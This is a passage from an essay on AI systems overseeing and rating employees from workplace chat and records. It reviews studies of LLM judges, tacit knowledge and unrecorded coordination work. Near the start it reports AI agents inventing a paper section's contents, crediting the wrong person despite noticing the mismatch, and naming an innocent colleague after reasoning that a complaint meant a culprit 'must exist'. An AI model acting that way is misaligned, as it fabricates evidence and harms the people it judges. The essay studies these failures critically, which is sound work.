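Li and colleagues found that agents asked to name the top contributor to a project sometimes resorted to counting messages. But the person who posts most may be running experiments on a system designed by someone who posts less. Agents also mistook plans for finished work. If a team had only discussed adding a section to a paper, an agent asked about that section might invent its contents from nearby files. This mistake would favor employees who announce a lot of work but complete little of it.

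One question was worded as if Jordan had recommended dropping a condition from an experiment. The agent found Nancy's message proposing this and Jordan's message agreeing. It noted in its reasoning that the messages didn't match the question, but still gave Jordan the credit.

In a more worrying case, the agent was told that someone had complained about a team member who kept dismissing a particular colleague's results, and was asked for both names. The test's designers had planted a pattern in which Ryan doubted Marcus. The agent searched nearly every channel and found no clear case, but reasoned that because of the complaint "it must exist somewhere." It named Chris, who had been finding bugs in Alex's code, as the culprit and Alex as the victim.

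Systems differ widely in how they handle a question with a false assumption in it. GPT-6 Astra gave a specific answer first and corrected the assumption only at the end in 25 percent of the tasks meant to test this, compared with 8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. This matters more for an overseer than for most search tools, because a personnel department will often start from an accusation, which may be false.

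Working out what somebody knows is harder still. Watanabe and Ishimaru (2026), in *Can AI Guess What You Know?*, gave seven models a real company's Slack messages from 2017 to 2024 and asked them to estimate each person's knowledge of the technologies and concepts mentioned. Twenty-seven people then rated their own knowledge from 0 to 100. The models' average error ranged from 21 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 33 for GPT-4o. Estimates tended to be poor for people with very few messages, but above that level, more messages did not reliably improve them. The researchers suggest that much of what people post is acknowledgement or small talk, and that Slack holds only part of their work.

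People are not perfect judges of their own knowledge, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. But the results probably look too good, because participants rated only the terms that the models had extracted from the messages. A skill that never came up in chat couldn't count as an error.

### Rating

To rate someone's work, a language model reads a description of it and gives it a mark. The most direct study of this, *When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026), tested GPT-5-mini on three tasks with increasingly objective information.

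The two economists first asked the model to rate the chief executives of the S&P 500 companies from 1 to 5, giving it only each person's name and company. About 60 percent received the middle mark, "meets expectations". When the instructions reserved the lowest mark for the worst fifth of the executives, the model gave it to 0.2 percent of them. Human managers also rate generously and cluster their marks around the middle. The economists think that models pick up the habit from human writing about performance, which tends to be kind.

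The model did better on job applications, which another copy of the model had written to a set level of quality. When it rated five applications at a time and was told what share should get each mark, its marks came close to the intended spread.

The third task used an earlier experiment in which online workers typed out text from hard-to-read images. Human raters saw a worker's score on one of ten pages, along with figures for the whole group, and rated the worker's overall performance from 0 to 100. When they knew the rating would decide the worker's bonus, they rated the worker about 10 points higher. GPT-5-mini received the same information, and its ratings did not change when a bonus depended on them. Its average error was about 9 points smaller than the human raters' when no bonus depended on the rating and nearly 13 points smaller when one did.

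That is a strong result for AI rating, but it depends on the experimenters having picked the page at random, which made it a fair sample of the worker's output. The written record of Ruth's year is not a fair sample, because it contains her tickets but leaves out her conversations. Even a rater that made perfect use of this record would rate her too low.

Other studies also find that models judge text well. *From Text to Insight* (2026) compared model and human ratings of 744 pieces of knowledge work, using panels of experts as the standard. The best models' ratings correlated at up to 0.62 with the experts' consensus, compared with 0.50 for the pooled ratings of ordinary human raters. Newer models showed little sign of the halo effect, in which one good quality raises the marks for everything else. In *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026), GPT-5.4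 rated clinical communication about as well as the better human raters.

A model may agree with experts without having evaluated the work. In *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores*, Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues (2026) had three older models score 58 journal articles from one university department. The scores agreed moderately well with the department's own ratings, whether the models received the full text or just the title and abstract. The researchers conclude that the models were guessing, since nobody can check an article's methods from its title. An AI overseer could likewise agree with managers by responding to job titles and confident prose.

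### What AI judges prefer

Much of the research on bias comes from AI developers, who use language models to judge other models' answers. Early studies found that these judges preferred longer answers, but newer judges may not. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including leading models as of April 2026, and found almost no correlation between an answer's length and the verdict (below 0.011 in every case).

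Deliberate padding is a harsher test because it adds words without adding content. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), Gemini and Llama models preferred the padded version, a Claude model preferred the shorter one, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) told judges to ignore length and padded the better of two answers. The padding changed some verdicts from all five 2026 models they tested, so those models seem to penalize it. Judges in these tests compared two texts, but an overseer may score one at a time. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested single-text scoring in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* and found that strong judges generally gave lower marks to texts containing features meant to sway them.

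There is stronger evidence that models prefer model-written text. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) found that models chose products and papers with model-written descriptions more often than human judges did. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested for a similar preference in hiring. The researchers took 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was common, had several models write their own versions, and asked each model to choose. The larger models strongly preferred their own versions to the human ones, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. Telling the model to ignore where a résumé came from, or adding the votes of smaller models, cut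 the bias by 17 to 63 percent.

The 2026 studies disagree about whether models favour their own text in particular:

- In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), all eight judges favoured medical answers from their own model, and the quality of the answers did not explain it.
- *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) went back to the results of the 2024 experiments and found that models like model-written text in general, with no detectable extra preference for their own.
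- *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had models judge selections from a shared list, which carry no writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know the source. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, whether or not the label was true.

These results are consistent with each other if the preference is mostly for style, since it vanished when the researchers removed style. The résumé study also fits this explanation, because GPT-4o clearly preferred its own text to human text but did not consistently prefer it to other models' text. Which explanation is right may not matter much for an office, since under either one, staff who draft their updates with an AI assistant could gain an advantage over those who write their own. None of these studies tested the effect on performance reviews, and the résumé experiment used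 models that are now two or more years old.

Vendors may also quote figures that make an AI judge look better than it is. Suppose a manager and a model each give "meets expectations" to 80 percent of staff and "exceeds expectations" to the rest, at random. They will agree on 68 percent of people by luck alone. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

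If the two actually agree on 85 percent of staff, kappa is (0.85 − 0.68) ÷ 0.32, or about 0.53. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Norman and colleagues found a similar drop on a widely used test, where judges with about 85 percent raw agreement had a kappa near 0.48.

Consistency can mislead in the same way. Two of their judges gave nearly identical verdicts on repeated runs while clearly favouring answers based on the order they appeared in. Lukassen and colleagues found that this sensitivity to order has almost disappeared in 2026 models, but a model with any other bias, such as undervaluing terse writers, will still repeat it on every run.

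### How human managers compare

The alternative to an AI overseer is usually a manager, and managers do not rate people very well. *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings* (Scullen, Mount and Goff, 2000) analysed ratings of about 4,500 managers in two data sets. Each manager gave a self-rating and was also rated by two bosses, two peers and two subordinates. In one data set, the rater's personal tendencies accounted for 62 percent of the variation in ratings, while the manager's performance accounted for 21 percent. In the other, the figures were 53 and 25 percent.

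The study is old, and its ratings were used for staff development, not to decide pay. Researchers also dispute how much of the variation is error. *Rater source factors represent important subcomponents of the criterion construct space* argues that bosses, peers and subordinates see different sides of a person, and that their views may be equally valid. Scullen and colleagues found only small differences between those groups, and most of the disagreement was between individuals. But individuals also see different things. The new hire whom Ruth helped would have good reason to rate her highly, while a colleague who was out that day wouldn't know about the help. Some of what looks like bias may therefore come from raters having seen different parts of a person's work.

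This suggests one advantage of asking several people, since each has seen part of the work and some of their quirks will cancel out. Asking the same model seven times gives seven readings of one record, with the same gaps and largely the same preferences. An AI overseer does apply one standard to everyone, which matters a great deal to anyone with a harsh or hostile manager. It may well be the better rater of written work. Whether it is better at rating a whole job depends on how much of the job is in writing, which the studies above don't measure.

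### Does reading prose avoid the problem?

The best reply to Scott is that an AI overseer can read everything, so it doesn't need the crude categories used by the officials he describes. It can notice a message thanking Ruth for helping a new hire with failing code, even if no form has a box for that. It can also judge an engineer and a recruiter by different standards without anyone designing two forms.

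The tests support this reply. In *SlackBench*, the questions about behaviour asked agents to identify, for example, a person who was letting others do the work. The designers spread the evidence over many conversations, so no single message gave the answer. The best agents got 83 percent of these questions right, against 75 percent for people. There were only 20 questions, so the lead amounts to one or two answers, but software that counts tickets couldn't have attempted any of them.

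Keeping the prose also lets a company change its mind about what to measure. No one could have used the German treasury's timber accounts to answer a later question about fodder, but a manager with a searchable archive can ask in December who helped the new hires, even if nobody thought to track it in January.

Companies often go back to categories at the end, because they still want ratings that they can compare and tie to pay. In Rilke and Sliwka's study, about 60 percent of the chief executives received a 3, although they had led very different companies through very different years. A company could avoid this by keeping the written assessment and dropping the number. The technology allows this, so it is a management choice.

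No way of reading can recover an event that left no text. Information theory expresses this limit as the data-processing inequality. If the summary depends on Ruth's work only through the record, then:

information the summary carries about her work ≤ information the record carries about her work

A better model can get closer to the limit by making better use of small traces. If the billing team's rebuild stops abruptly on a Tuesday, a good model may infer that someone stepped in. It would need another trace, such as a line reading "thanks Ruth", to identify that person. Even with plenty of text, the reason for an event may be missing. In *Employee listening* (Green, 2026), Robin Erickson of The Conference Board, a business research group, says software that tracks mood in Slack can show that a pattern exists, but employers have to ask people why.

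When work leaves no trace, the model can only rely on what is typical. It might assume that engineers who close few tickets spend a lot of time helping others, and raise Ruth's rating. It would then also have to raise the rating of an engineer who closed few tickets because he did very little.

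## Knowledge that people use but do not write down

An AI overseer misses some knowledge because nobody got round to writing it down, and a company can fix that by asking people to write more. Other knowledge is unwritten because the people who have it can't put it into words, and asking them to write more may produce documents that still leave it out. The two cases are hard to tell apart from the outside, since an expert who says "you get a feel for it" may be unable to explain or may never have tried.

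### Knowing more than we can tell

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, set out the standard account of this knowledge in *Tacit Knowing* (1962). He starts with a cyclist, who stays upright by making many small, coordinated muscle movements. She must know how to make them, since she does, but she can't say what they are and may be completely wrong about how they work.

Polanyi explains this by separating two ways of knowing a thing. We can attend to it, or we can rely on it while attending to something else. A batsman attends to the ball and relies on the bat, and if he looks at the bat he misses the stroke. Nobody can fully do both with the same object at once, so the parts of a skill are hard to report while the skill is in use. (Say the word "table" twenty times while listening to the sound, Polanyi suggests, and the meaning drains out of it.)

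He thinks that judgement, which office work also relies on, works in the same way. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but she can't use the list until she has practised at the bedside. A taxonomist needs years of practice to place new specimens among 800,000 known species of insect. Both learn to recognise things by features that they can only partly list.

Polanyi considers two objections. The first is that an observer can write down a skilled worker's movements. He agrees, and thinks such studies are useful for training, but says they are always incomplete, because a learner who has practised every movement must still find the knack of combining them. The second is that teachers obviously pass on skills. Polanyi replies that teaching works because an intelligent pupil fills in what the instructions leave out.

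Both replies are about what one person can put into words for another, and neither shows that the unspoken part leaves no evidence. One of Polanyi's own examples suggests that it can leave some. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated when he was shown photographs of his suspected accomplice, Gold, and recognised him only when he saw a film of him walking about. Fuchs could not have written down what made the difference, but the film contained it. So a film, or a large enough collection of messages, may capture knowledge that a person can't put into words.

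*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* points out that Polanyi's later slogan, "we can know more than we can tell", could mean that people can never tell some of what they know, or only that they can't tell all of it at once. If the second reading is right, a patient interviewer could learn everything an expert knows, one piece at a time.

### Why people don't write things down

In the early 1970s, the sociologist of science Harry Collins studied how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser, and a referee told him that his subject was tacit knowledge. Nearly forty years later, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he admitted that all his earlier writing had treated three kinds of it as one. He now distinguishes them by the obstacle to making each one explicit, and stresses that most skilled work involves all three.

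*Relational* tacit knowledge is what people could tell but haven't. They may be keeping a secret, or they may not realize that the other person needs to know. Collins found that no scientist built the laser from written sources alone, and that everyone who succeeded had been in personal contact with someone who knew how. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) describes what the circuit diagrams left out. The laser needed a capacitor about the size of a car battery, which would naturally go on the bench. In lasers that worked, the builders had mounted it upside down in a frame above the top electrode, which kept the connecting wire short. A longer wire had too much inductance, meaning that it resisted the sudden surge of current, and the laser failed. At first, scientists could copy the arrangement successfully without knowing that the wire's length mattered.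 Later they understood this and wrote it down.

More documentation can capture this kind of knowledge, at least a bit at a time, but the writer has to guess what the reader doesn't know, and new unwritten tricks keep appearing as the work changes. Recording has the advantage of capturing details that nobody thinks to mention. A photograph of a working laser, for example, would have shown the short wire. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that if no one was aware of the wire's importance, copying it was not knowledge of any kind. That may be right philosophically, but the photograph would still have helped a laboratory trying to build the laser.

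*Somatic* tacit knowledge is what the body can do. Polanyi gave a formula for staying up on a bicycle:

r ∝ v² / α

Here α is the angle by which the rider is off balance, v is the speed, and r is the radius of the curve that corrects it. At twice the speed, the same tilt requires a curve with four times the radius. No human can ride by working this out, but Collins notes that a robot with faster reactions might. Written instructions therefore give the learner little help. Recordings from cameras and sensors could help more, though mainly for a machine that will perform the task.

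*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* fairly objects that a robot on a bicycle shows something about the task of cycling but leaves the cyclist's own knowledge as tacit as before. Employers should distinguish the task from the worker's knowledge. A firm that wants to automate typing has to capture the task, but it can judge a typist by counting the mistakes on her pages, without knowing how her fingers find the keys. Unwritten skill causes trouble for an AI overseer mostly in jobs where the results also go unrecorded.

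*Collective* tacit knowledge is what a person knows through belonging to a community. Collins argues that machines can do much of a master baker's work, but cannot judge how far a finished loaf may fall short before it is unacceptable, because that depends on the people who eat bread. In an office, collective tacit knowledge might be knowing that when the finance director says "interesting", the project will not go ahead. A manual could include that rule, but the rule would be wrong when she says the word to a friend, and out of date when she leaves.

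Collins says that nobody can make this kind of knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", and adds that he isn't making a prophecy. Recording the group's conversations would capture part of it. Collins and Thorne discuss how large that part is.

### What a reader of text misses about a community

In a study published in 2014, Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper attacking the standard design of their detectors. A physics professor had written it, and one respondent called it "professionally done". The physicists still recognized it as fringe work and chose not to pursue it. Their reasons included never having heard of the journal or the author, a closed circle of authors citing one another, and a resemblance to other cranky attacks on relativity.

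Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgements mainly by talking within small groups of experts, and language models do not take part in those conversations. Their example does not test whether a model would have spotted the paper, and software could seemingly check several of the reasons, such as the author's thin publication record. Collins and Thorne concede that a model might reach similar criteria from written sources alone, but they worry that such statistics would also rule out every real innovation, since a new idea has no literature behind it. Physicists do consider odd ideas, especially from people who have earned respect. Collins and Thorne mention the attention physicists gave to Joseph Weber's claim that one type of detector was orders of magnitude more sensitive than anyone had believed.

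The same could happen with an AI overseer in a company. Two employees each propose something that sounds foolish. Their coworkers all know that one of them has been right about such things before, but no document connects her to those earlier successes.

Microphones in every meeting might not solve this. Collins and Thorne think that models could in principle learn more from speech. But physicists pick up the talk of a specialism only after a long general training, and Collins and Thorne doubt that a haphazard collection of recordings can replace learning in that order. Collins spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists and says he still lacked the apprenticeship in physics they had all had.

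They also count emails and texts between people who know each other in person as part of spoken conversation. If that is right, a company's chat archive already holds a good deal of collective knowledge, but the messages are written for people who already have that knowledge. The "EM paper" message that an agent failed on in the test by Li and colleagues was of this kind.

Collins ranked the three kinds of tacit knowledge by how hard they are to make explicit, with relational the easiest, somatic harder and collective the hardest. Language models have complicated that order because they have learned an enormous amount of general culture from text, including how to decline an invitation politely, without programmers writing the rules. Collins and Thorne even treat the success of such models as support for the view that knowledge belongs to groups. But the models still can't learn the culture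 of a particular twelve-person department where most people talk rather than write. This local knowledge overlaps heavily with Scott's métis.

### The photocopier technicians

The best-known study of such a group is Julian Orr's *Talking about Machines* (1996). Orr, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, followed the technicians who drove from customer to customer repairing photocopiers. Xerox gave them manuals with instructions to look up the error code, run the test it called for, and follow the branching steps until they reached a repair.

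The manuals worked for faults that their writers had foreseen. But parts wore out in odd combinations, and customers used the machines in ways nobody had planned. In one case that Orr describes, the error code pointed to the wrong part of the machine. The technician called in a specialist, who was equally puzzled, and the two spent hours testing the machine and telling each other about similar failures until the symptoms made sense. Technicians also told such stories over meals. A good story included the misleading signs and the repairs that hadn't worked, so a listener who met the same symptoms a year later might recognize them. *Building the Loop* (Rennie, Nabben and colleagues, 2026) cites this storytelling as a way of preserving diagnostic expertise that the official databases lacked.

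The technicians put their knowledge into words every day at lunch, so a lot of it could have been written down. In Collins's terms, this knowledge was relational, because the technicians could tell it but Xerox had no means of collecting it.

In the 1990s Xerox developed Eureka, a database of repair tips, with technicians in France and then extended it to other countries. A technician who solved an unusual problem could submit a short note giving the symptom, the cause and the fix. Experienced colleagues checked the note before it was published under the author's name. Contributors got recognition from other technicians but no payment. The database grew to tens of thousands of tips. In a story Xerox people liked to tell, a technician in Brazil was about to replace a machine worth around $40,000 when he found a tip from Canada that fixed it with a part costing less than a dollar.

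Xerox credited Eureka with saving about $100 million. The company was estimating the value of its own project, and the Brazilian repair is a hand-picked example, but even a small fraction of those savings would show that technicians could usefully write down many of their tips.

The usefulness of the tips depended on who was reading them, though. A tip could be three lines long because the reader, like Polanyi's intelligent pupil, brought the understanding it left out. He had already repaired hundreds of copiers and could tell whether the noise he heard was the one the tip described. Eureka spread the content of the stories to people who already had most of the skill, and it would have helped someone who had never opened a machine much less.

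Rennie and colleagues built a tool that lets members of an online community flag a chat message as worth keeping and then asks its author for permission to store it. People often needed more context to interpret a single message, so the team let researchers attach notes and links. An AI overseer probably needs such notes too, since even researchers who study the community need them.

### Two ways of knowing a customer

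Eureka drew on the people who did the repairs. But at the telecommunications company mentioned earlier, where sales staff pretended to follow the software's recommendations, data scientists unfamiliar with selling set out to change how salespeople knew their customers. In *Make Way for the Algorithms*, Pachidi, Berends and colleagues (2021) studied the attempt over two years.

The company employed 100 account managers to sell to other businesses. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Wrenching changes* (2020) reports that they had always relied on personal contact. They often had lunch with their clients, took them to sporting events and kept track of their families. The data scientists built models that predicted customers' needs from large historical datasets. According to Pachidi's doctoral thesis on the case, *Crunching the numbers* (2016), the two groups disagreed about where knowledge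 comes from, how people obtain it and what justifies a claim to have it.

The historical data probably contained little of what the account managers knew. *Personal Selling as a Knowledge-Based Activity*, a study based on observing and interviewing sales staff, found that what they told each other informally about customers was rarely recorded. Even their managers seemed to rely more on talking to people than on written reports. An account manager who noticed over lunch that a client had stopped complaining, and took it as a sign that the client was about to leave, would have had nothing to show a sceptical executive, while the data scientists could show a chart.

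The account managers didn't argue the point. They said they were using the new system but carried on as before, hoping it would go away. The data scientists hid how little the system was being used and told senior management that it was a great success. Management saw a tool that staff seemed to accept and experts praised, so it adopted the tool fully and eventually made the account managers redundant.

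Pachidi and colleagues say that the company's *regime of knowing* changed, meaning its settled sense of what is worth knowing, how to find it out, and who has the authority to decide. They warn that management made this radical change without real evidence that the new way worked better. The case doesn't show that the old way was better, either, and account managers have an interest in believing that lunch with customers is essential. The company could have compared the two ways by asking both groups to name the customers most likely to leave in the next quarter and counting who was right. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that it did.

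Pachidi and Huysman (2018), in *Organizational intelligence in the digital age*, use a telecommunications firm to illustrate both the losses and the gains from using algorithms. They write that algorithms often fail to capture the personal relationship between an account manager and a client, and that staff who rely too heavily on such tools may stop learning from direct experience. But an account manager who can see that a product package suits nobody may lack the standing to persuade the marketing department, and could use figures to convince it.

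This fieldwork covered only one company, so it can't show how often this happens. It does show how people with unwritten knowledge can lose a dispute that no one has settled on the evidence. The account managers also weakened their own position by claiming to use the system, because those claims were the only evidence that it suited them. An AI overseer reading the department's messages and reports might well have reported that the rollout went smoothly.

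### Learning a skill from its traces

Sometimes software does learn what experts can't explain. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 agents at a business software firm who provided customer support to small businesses by text chat. The firm introduced an AI assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents still waiting for it. The assistant followed each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could send, change or ignore.

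Its developer had trained it on earlier chats from the same firm. The data showed how each chat had gone, including whether the agent had solved the problem and how long that took, and identified the top performers. The system could therefore learn which questions and phrases went with good results without anyone asking the best agents how they worked, which they might not have been able to explain.

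Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems an hour on average. For less experienced and less skilled agents, the gain was about 30 percent. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. Agents who had the assistant and two months in the job did as well as agents who had worked there for more than six months without it.

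Two further findings suggest that the assistant was passing on skill as well as typing for people. Weaker agents began to write more like stronger ones, and when the assistant went down, agents who had been using it still worked faster than they had before they got it. Some of the gain must have come from the firm's existing technical documents, which the assistant also pointed agents to, but those documents don't explain the change in how weaker agents wrote.

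This doesn't refute Polanyi's claim, because the expert agents may have been no more able to explain their skill than the cyclist is. But their skill consisted largely of choosing what to type, so every use of it left a complete written record, and the firm had logged whether it worked.

The number of copies matters as much as their quality. Suppose the best agents, when a customer can't log in, ask which browser she is using before they do anything else. Agents who ask this solve 80 percent of such cases, and agents who don't solve 65 percent. To see whether a gap of that size could be chance, compare it with its standard error, the amount by which it would typically vary from sample to sample:

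standard error = √(0.80 × 0.20 / n + 0.65 × 0.35 / n)

where n is the number of chats of each type. With 500 of each, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, and the 15-point gap stands out clearly. With six of each, it is about 25 points, and the gap tells us nothing. (These numbers are invented. Even with 500 chats, agents who ask about browsers might simply be better agents in other ways, so the system could learn a habit that goes with success without causing it.)

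The study's results fit this reasoning. The assistant helped most with moderately rare problems. Agents already knew how to handle the common ones, and the system had too few examples of the rarest ones to learn from.

The study's findings also make it harder to rate individuals. When a novice resolves more problems because the assistant suggests what an expert would have typed, the novice's figures improve. The expert's figures barely move, although her old chats contributed to the improvement. An AI overseer that compared this year's figures with last year's would report that the novice had improved and the expert had stalled. The economists ask whether firms should pay top performers for the value of their data.

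### A test for a particular job

Customer support met three conditions that many jobs don't. The skill left traces, somebody recorded the outcomes, and similar situations came up again and again. A reader can ask about each of these for any skill that a company hopes an AI system will learn or judge:

| Skill | Does it leave traces? | Are outcomes recorded? | Does the situation recur? |
|---|---|---|---|
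| Answering support chats | Yes, the full text | Yes, for every chat | Thousands of times |
| Diagnosing a photocopier | Partly, in tips and orders for parts | Mostly, since a bad repair leads to another call | Often across the whole company, rarely for one technician |
| Sensing that a client is about to leave | Very few | Yes, when the contract ends or renews | Fairly often, but clients differ |
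| Noticing that two teams are about to do the same work | Very few | No, because the wasted work never happens | A few times a year |

The remedy depends on which column fails. If a skill leaves no traces, the company can try recording it or asking for short notes, as Xerox did. If there are traces but no outcomes, somebody has to follow up. Each quarter, a firm could ask account managers to list the clients they are worried about, then check the list against renewals. That takes ten minutes, and the telecommunications company would have learned a good deal from it.

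Repeated cases are the hardest thing to give an AI overseer. A decision to enter a new market, or to hire a particular finance director, may come up once in ten years, under conditions that won't return. Recording every meeting about it gives the overseer plenty of text but only one result. The overseer may still read the arguments intelligently, using what it knows about other companies, but it can't learn from one case who in this company has good judgement. A larger company, or several that share data, can collect more cases. Eureka pooled cases from many technicians, which made it worthwhile to write up a fault that one of them might see only once in a career.

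The test works better on skills than on job titles, since most jobs combine several skills. Someone assessing Ruth could list ten recent occasions when her judgement made a difference and go through the columns for each. Her bug fixes would pass easily because the code is there and either works or doesn't, but the Tuesday conversation fails on all three columns.

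## Coordination and help that leave little trace

Ruth's Tuesday conversation took judgement, but it was ordinary work. Two teams had each made a sensible plan, the plans clashed, and somebody had to notice and sort it out. Sociologists call this *articulation work*, which means fitting tasks and people together and repairing plans when they fail. Head nurses, secretaries and air traffic controllers do a lot of it. Someone who prints a handout ten minutes before a talk because the host forgot to order a projector is also doing it.

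A project plan rarely lists articulation work, since nobody knows in advance what will go wrong. The work is also harder to notice when somebody does it well, because the plan then seems to have worked by itself. If Ruth had arrived six weeks later, the company would have held a meeting about the duplicated rebuild, and her name would have been in the notes.

Star and Strauss (1999), in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*, argue that no work is visible or invisible in itself. People judge work by indicators, such as straining muscles or a finished object, which change with the setting. The podcast Talking About Organizations summarizes the cases they discuss. In some, people see neither the worker nor the work. In others, they see the product but not the worker, as when a hotel guest finds the room clean but never meets the cleaner, or the worker but not the work, as when a nurse who seems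 to be chatting with a patient is checking whether he is confused.

An AI overseer changes which indicators count. On the office floor, colleagues could see Ruth walking between desks, while Dana might have seemed to be typing all day. The written record shows Dana's work but little of Ruth's. Star and Strauss expected the chain of inference between the work and the person judging it to grow longer as industry changed, and judging people from a one-page summary of a year's messages requires a long chain.

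More records would not give the overseer a neutral view either. *Making work visible* (Suchman, 2016; first published in 1995) treats every representation of work as an interpretation, including those the workers make themselves. A status update written by a project manager to reassure a client will describe a bad week differently from the engineers' messages to each other, and both will leave things out.

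### Working to rule

The work-to-rule strike is the closest thing to an experiment in removing undocumented work. Scott describes how Paris taxi drivers with a grievance brought the city's traffic to a halt by all obeying every article of the traffic code. During a long dispute at Caterpillar, the construction machinery maker, workers went back to the procedures the engineers had specified, which they knew were slower than the methods they had worked out on the job.

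In an office, a work-to-rule would probably improve the written record. Every request would have a ticket, every change would wait for approval, and nobody would do unlogged favours. An AI overseer that checked whether people followed the process would find few problems until deadlines slipped.

These strikes exaggerate how much a normal day depends on informal work, because strikers deliberately pick the most obstructive reading of each rule.

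People also keep some informal work out of the record. Goedecke, who calls his own advice about backchannels "dangerous", writes that an engineer who announces she got a change made through a friend on another team may be punished, even if her managers wanted her to do it. Telling engineers to document such favours would therefore stop some of the favours.

### Measuring what a person adds to a team

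In *Team Players*, Weidmann and Deming (2021) tested whether some people really are good for a team. They first measured how well each participant did alone on three kinds of problem: memorizing words, pictures and stories; spotting patterns in shapes; and finding the highest value of a hidden function by guessing. Then they put people into random groups of three, each with one stronger, one middling and one weaker problem-solver, and gave the groups similar problems. Most people worked in four groups over two lab visits. The final sample was 255 people in 343 groups.

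The members' own scores give a prediction for each group, and the method looks at what is left over:

group's surplus = group's score − score predicted from its members' own skill

person's index = average surplus of the groups that person joined

Suppose Asha joins four groups that beat their predictions by 4, 5, 3 and 4 points. Her index is 4. With only one group, nobody could tell whether the surplus came from Asha, from one of the other two, or from how the three got on. Repeatedly assigning her to groups at random separates her effect from her teammates'.

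A person one standard deviation higher on this index raised a group's result by 0.13 standard deviations, enough to move a group from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. This effect was about 65 percent as large as that of individual skill at the task. If people did not differ as team players, an effect this large would occur by chance less than 3 percent of the time.

Weidmann and Deming found weaker evidence when they tested, as planned, whether the index predicted results on a fourth problem, a code-breaking task that 85 groups completed. Groups with a higher average index did better, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.185). Groups with at least one outstanding team player did clearly better, though that comparison was not in the original plan.

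The best predictor of a good team player was the score on a test in which people look at photographs of eyes and choose which of four emotions each pair expresses. The correlation was only 0.16, partly because four groups are too few to measure anyone's index well. IQ did not predict the index once the researchers adjusted for skill at the tasks. Neither did sex, age, education or any of the three personality traits they measured.

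Each group chose a "Reporter" to type in its answers, and being chosen was unrelated to being a good team player. An AI overseer that read only the answer log would have seen the Reporter's entries but nothing about who had helped.

In the memory task, 92 percent of groups divided the material so that each member memorized something different. People remembered more when their teammates had scored well on the eyes test, although those teammates hadn't seen the material and couldn't supply the answers. A one-standard-deviation rise in the teammates' average eyes-test score improved a person's own result by 0.09 standard deviations. A rating based on individual results would therefore credit part of the helpful teammate's contribution to someone else.

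Weidmann and Deming think team players got others to try harder. On the shapes task, 5 percent of groups with a strong team player finished early, compared with 13 percent of other groups, and groups that rushed got fewer answers right. The researchers found no evidence that team players were better at matching people to tasks, which is closer to what Ruth does. The problems in the experiment were simple and left little room for such matching, so the results are better evidence for the value of encouragement than for the value of coordination.

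*What Drives Team Success?* (2025) found the same effect on a much larger scale, in millions of online matches where the system assigned teammates almost at random. Some players consistently improved their team's results, even after the researchers controlled for mechanical skill, tactics and how well the teammates knew each other. The effect was stronger in larger teams and in teams that had played together before. Goedecke says large software companies make the convenient assumption that they can move engineers around without losing much. If offices resemble these matches at all, a company that reshuffles its teams also loses some of the benefit of its best team players.

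These studies show that help has measurable value, but people may still supply too little of it. In *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* (2026), pairs of players could invest in a shared team skill, which benefited them only if both then chose a joint task over a safe individual one. Players invested much less than would have been best for them, though investing was risky because partners sometimes chose the safe task. Players also responded strongly to incentives, and the paper suggests team bonuses as a remedy. By the same logic, a rating system that counts only individual output should reduce such investment further, though the experiment did not test one.

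### Who does the work that earns no credit

Every organization has necessary tasks that everyone would prefer to leave to a colleague, such as writing the report or planning the party. Babcock, Recalde and colleagues (2017), in *Gender Differences in Accepting and Receiving Requests for Tasks with Low Promotability*, studied who ends up doing them. Many of these tasks are recorded, as in a committee's list of members, but earn little credit because the organization gives them little weight. When the researchers asked 48 academics at Carnegie Mellon University how a junior colleague should spend 50 extra hours to improve their chance of promotion, about 90 percent ranked research papers and conference talks above committee work.

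The researchers also obtained data from a large public university where the chair of the faculty senate had emailed 3,271 academics to ask for committee volunteers. Few people of either sex agreed, but women agreed at more than twice the rate of men. Women were about a quarter of the academics there and held 37.5 percent of the committee seats.

Women might enjoy committees more, so the team ran a laboratory experiment in which the task was clicking a button. Students sat at computers in anonymous groups of three and had two minutes for one of them to click. If nobody did, each received $1. If somebody did, that person received $1.25 and the other two received $2 each. Each student therefore gained if anyone clicked, but gained more if someone else did. Someone clicked 84 percent of the time, usually in the last two seconds. Over ten rounds, women clicked about 50 percent more often than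 men.

The second experiment was the same except that everyone in the room was the same sex, and the difference disappeared. Women volunteered less than they had in mixed groups, men volunteered more, and all-male groups found a volunteer about as often as all-female ones. If women had clicked more because they were more generous or more cautious, they should have kept doing so among other women. Babcock and colleagues conclude that people of both sexes expect women to volunteer and act on that expectation.

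A third experiment added a person who saw photographs of the three group members and asked one of them to click. Both male and female requesters asked women more often, and women were more likely than men to agree when asked.

| Measure | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Academics who volunteered for a senate committee | 7.0% | 2.6% |
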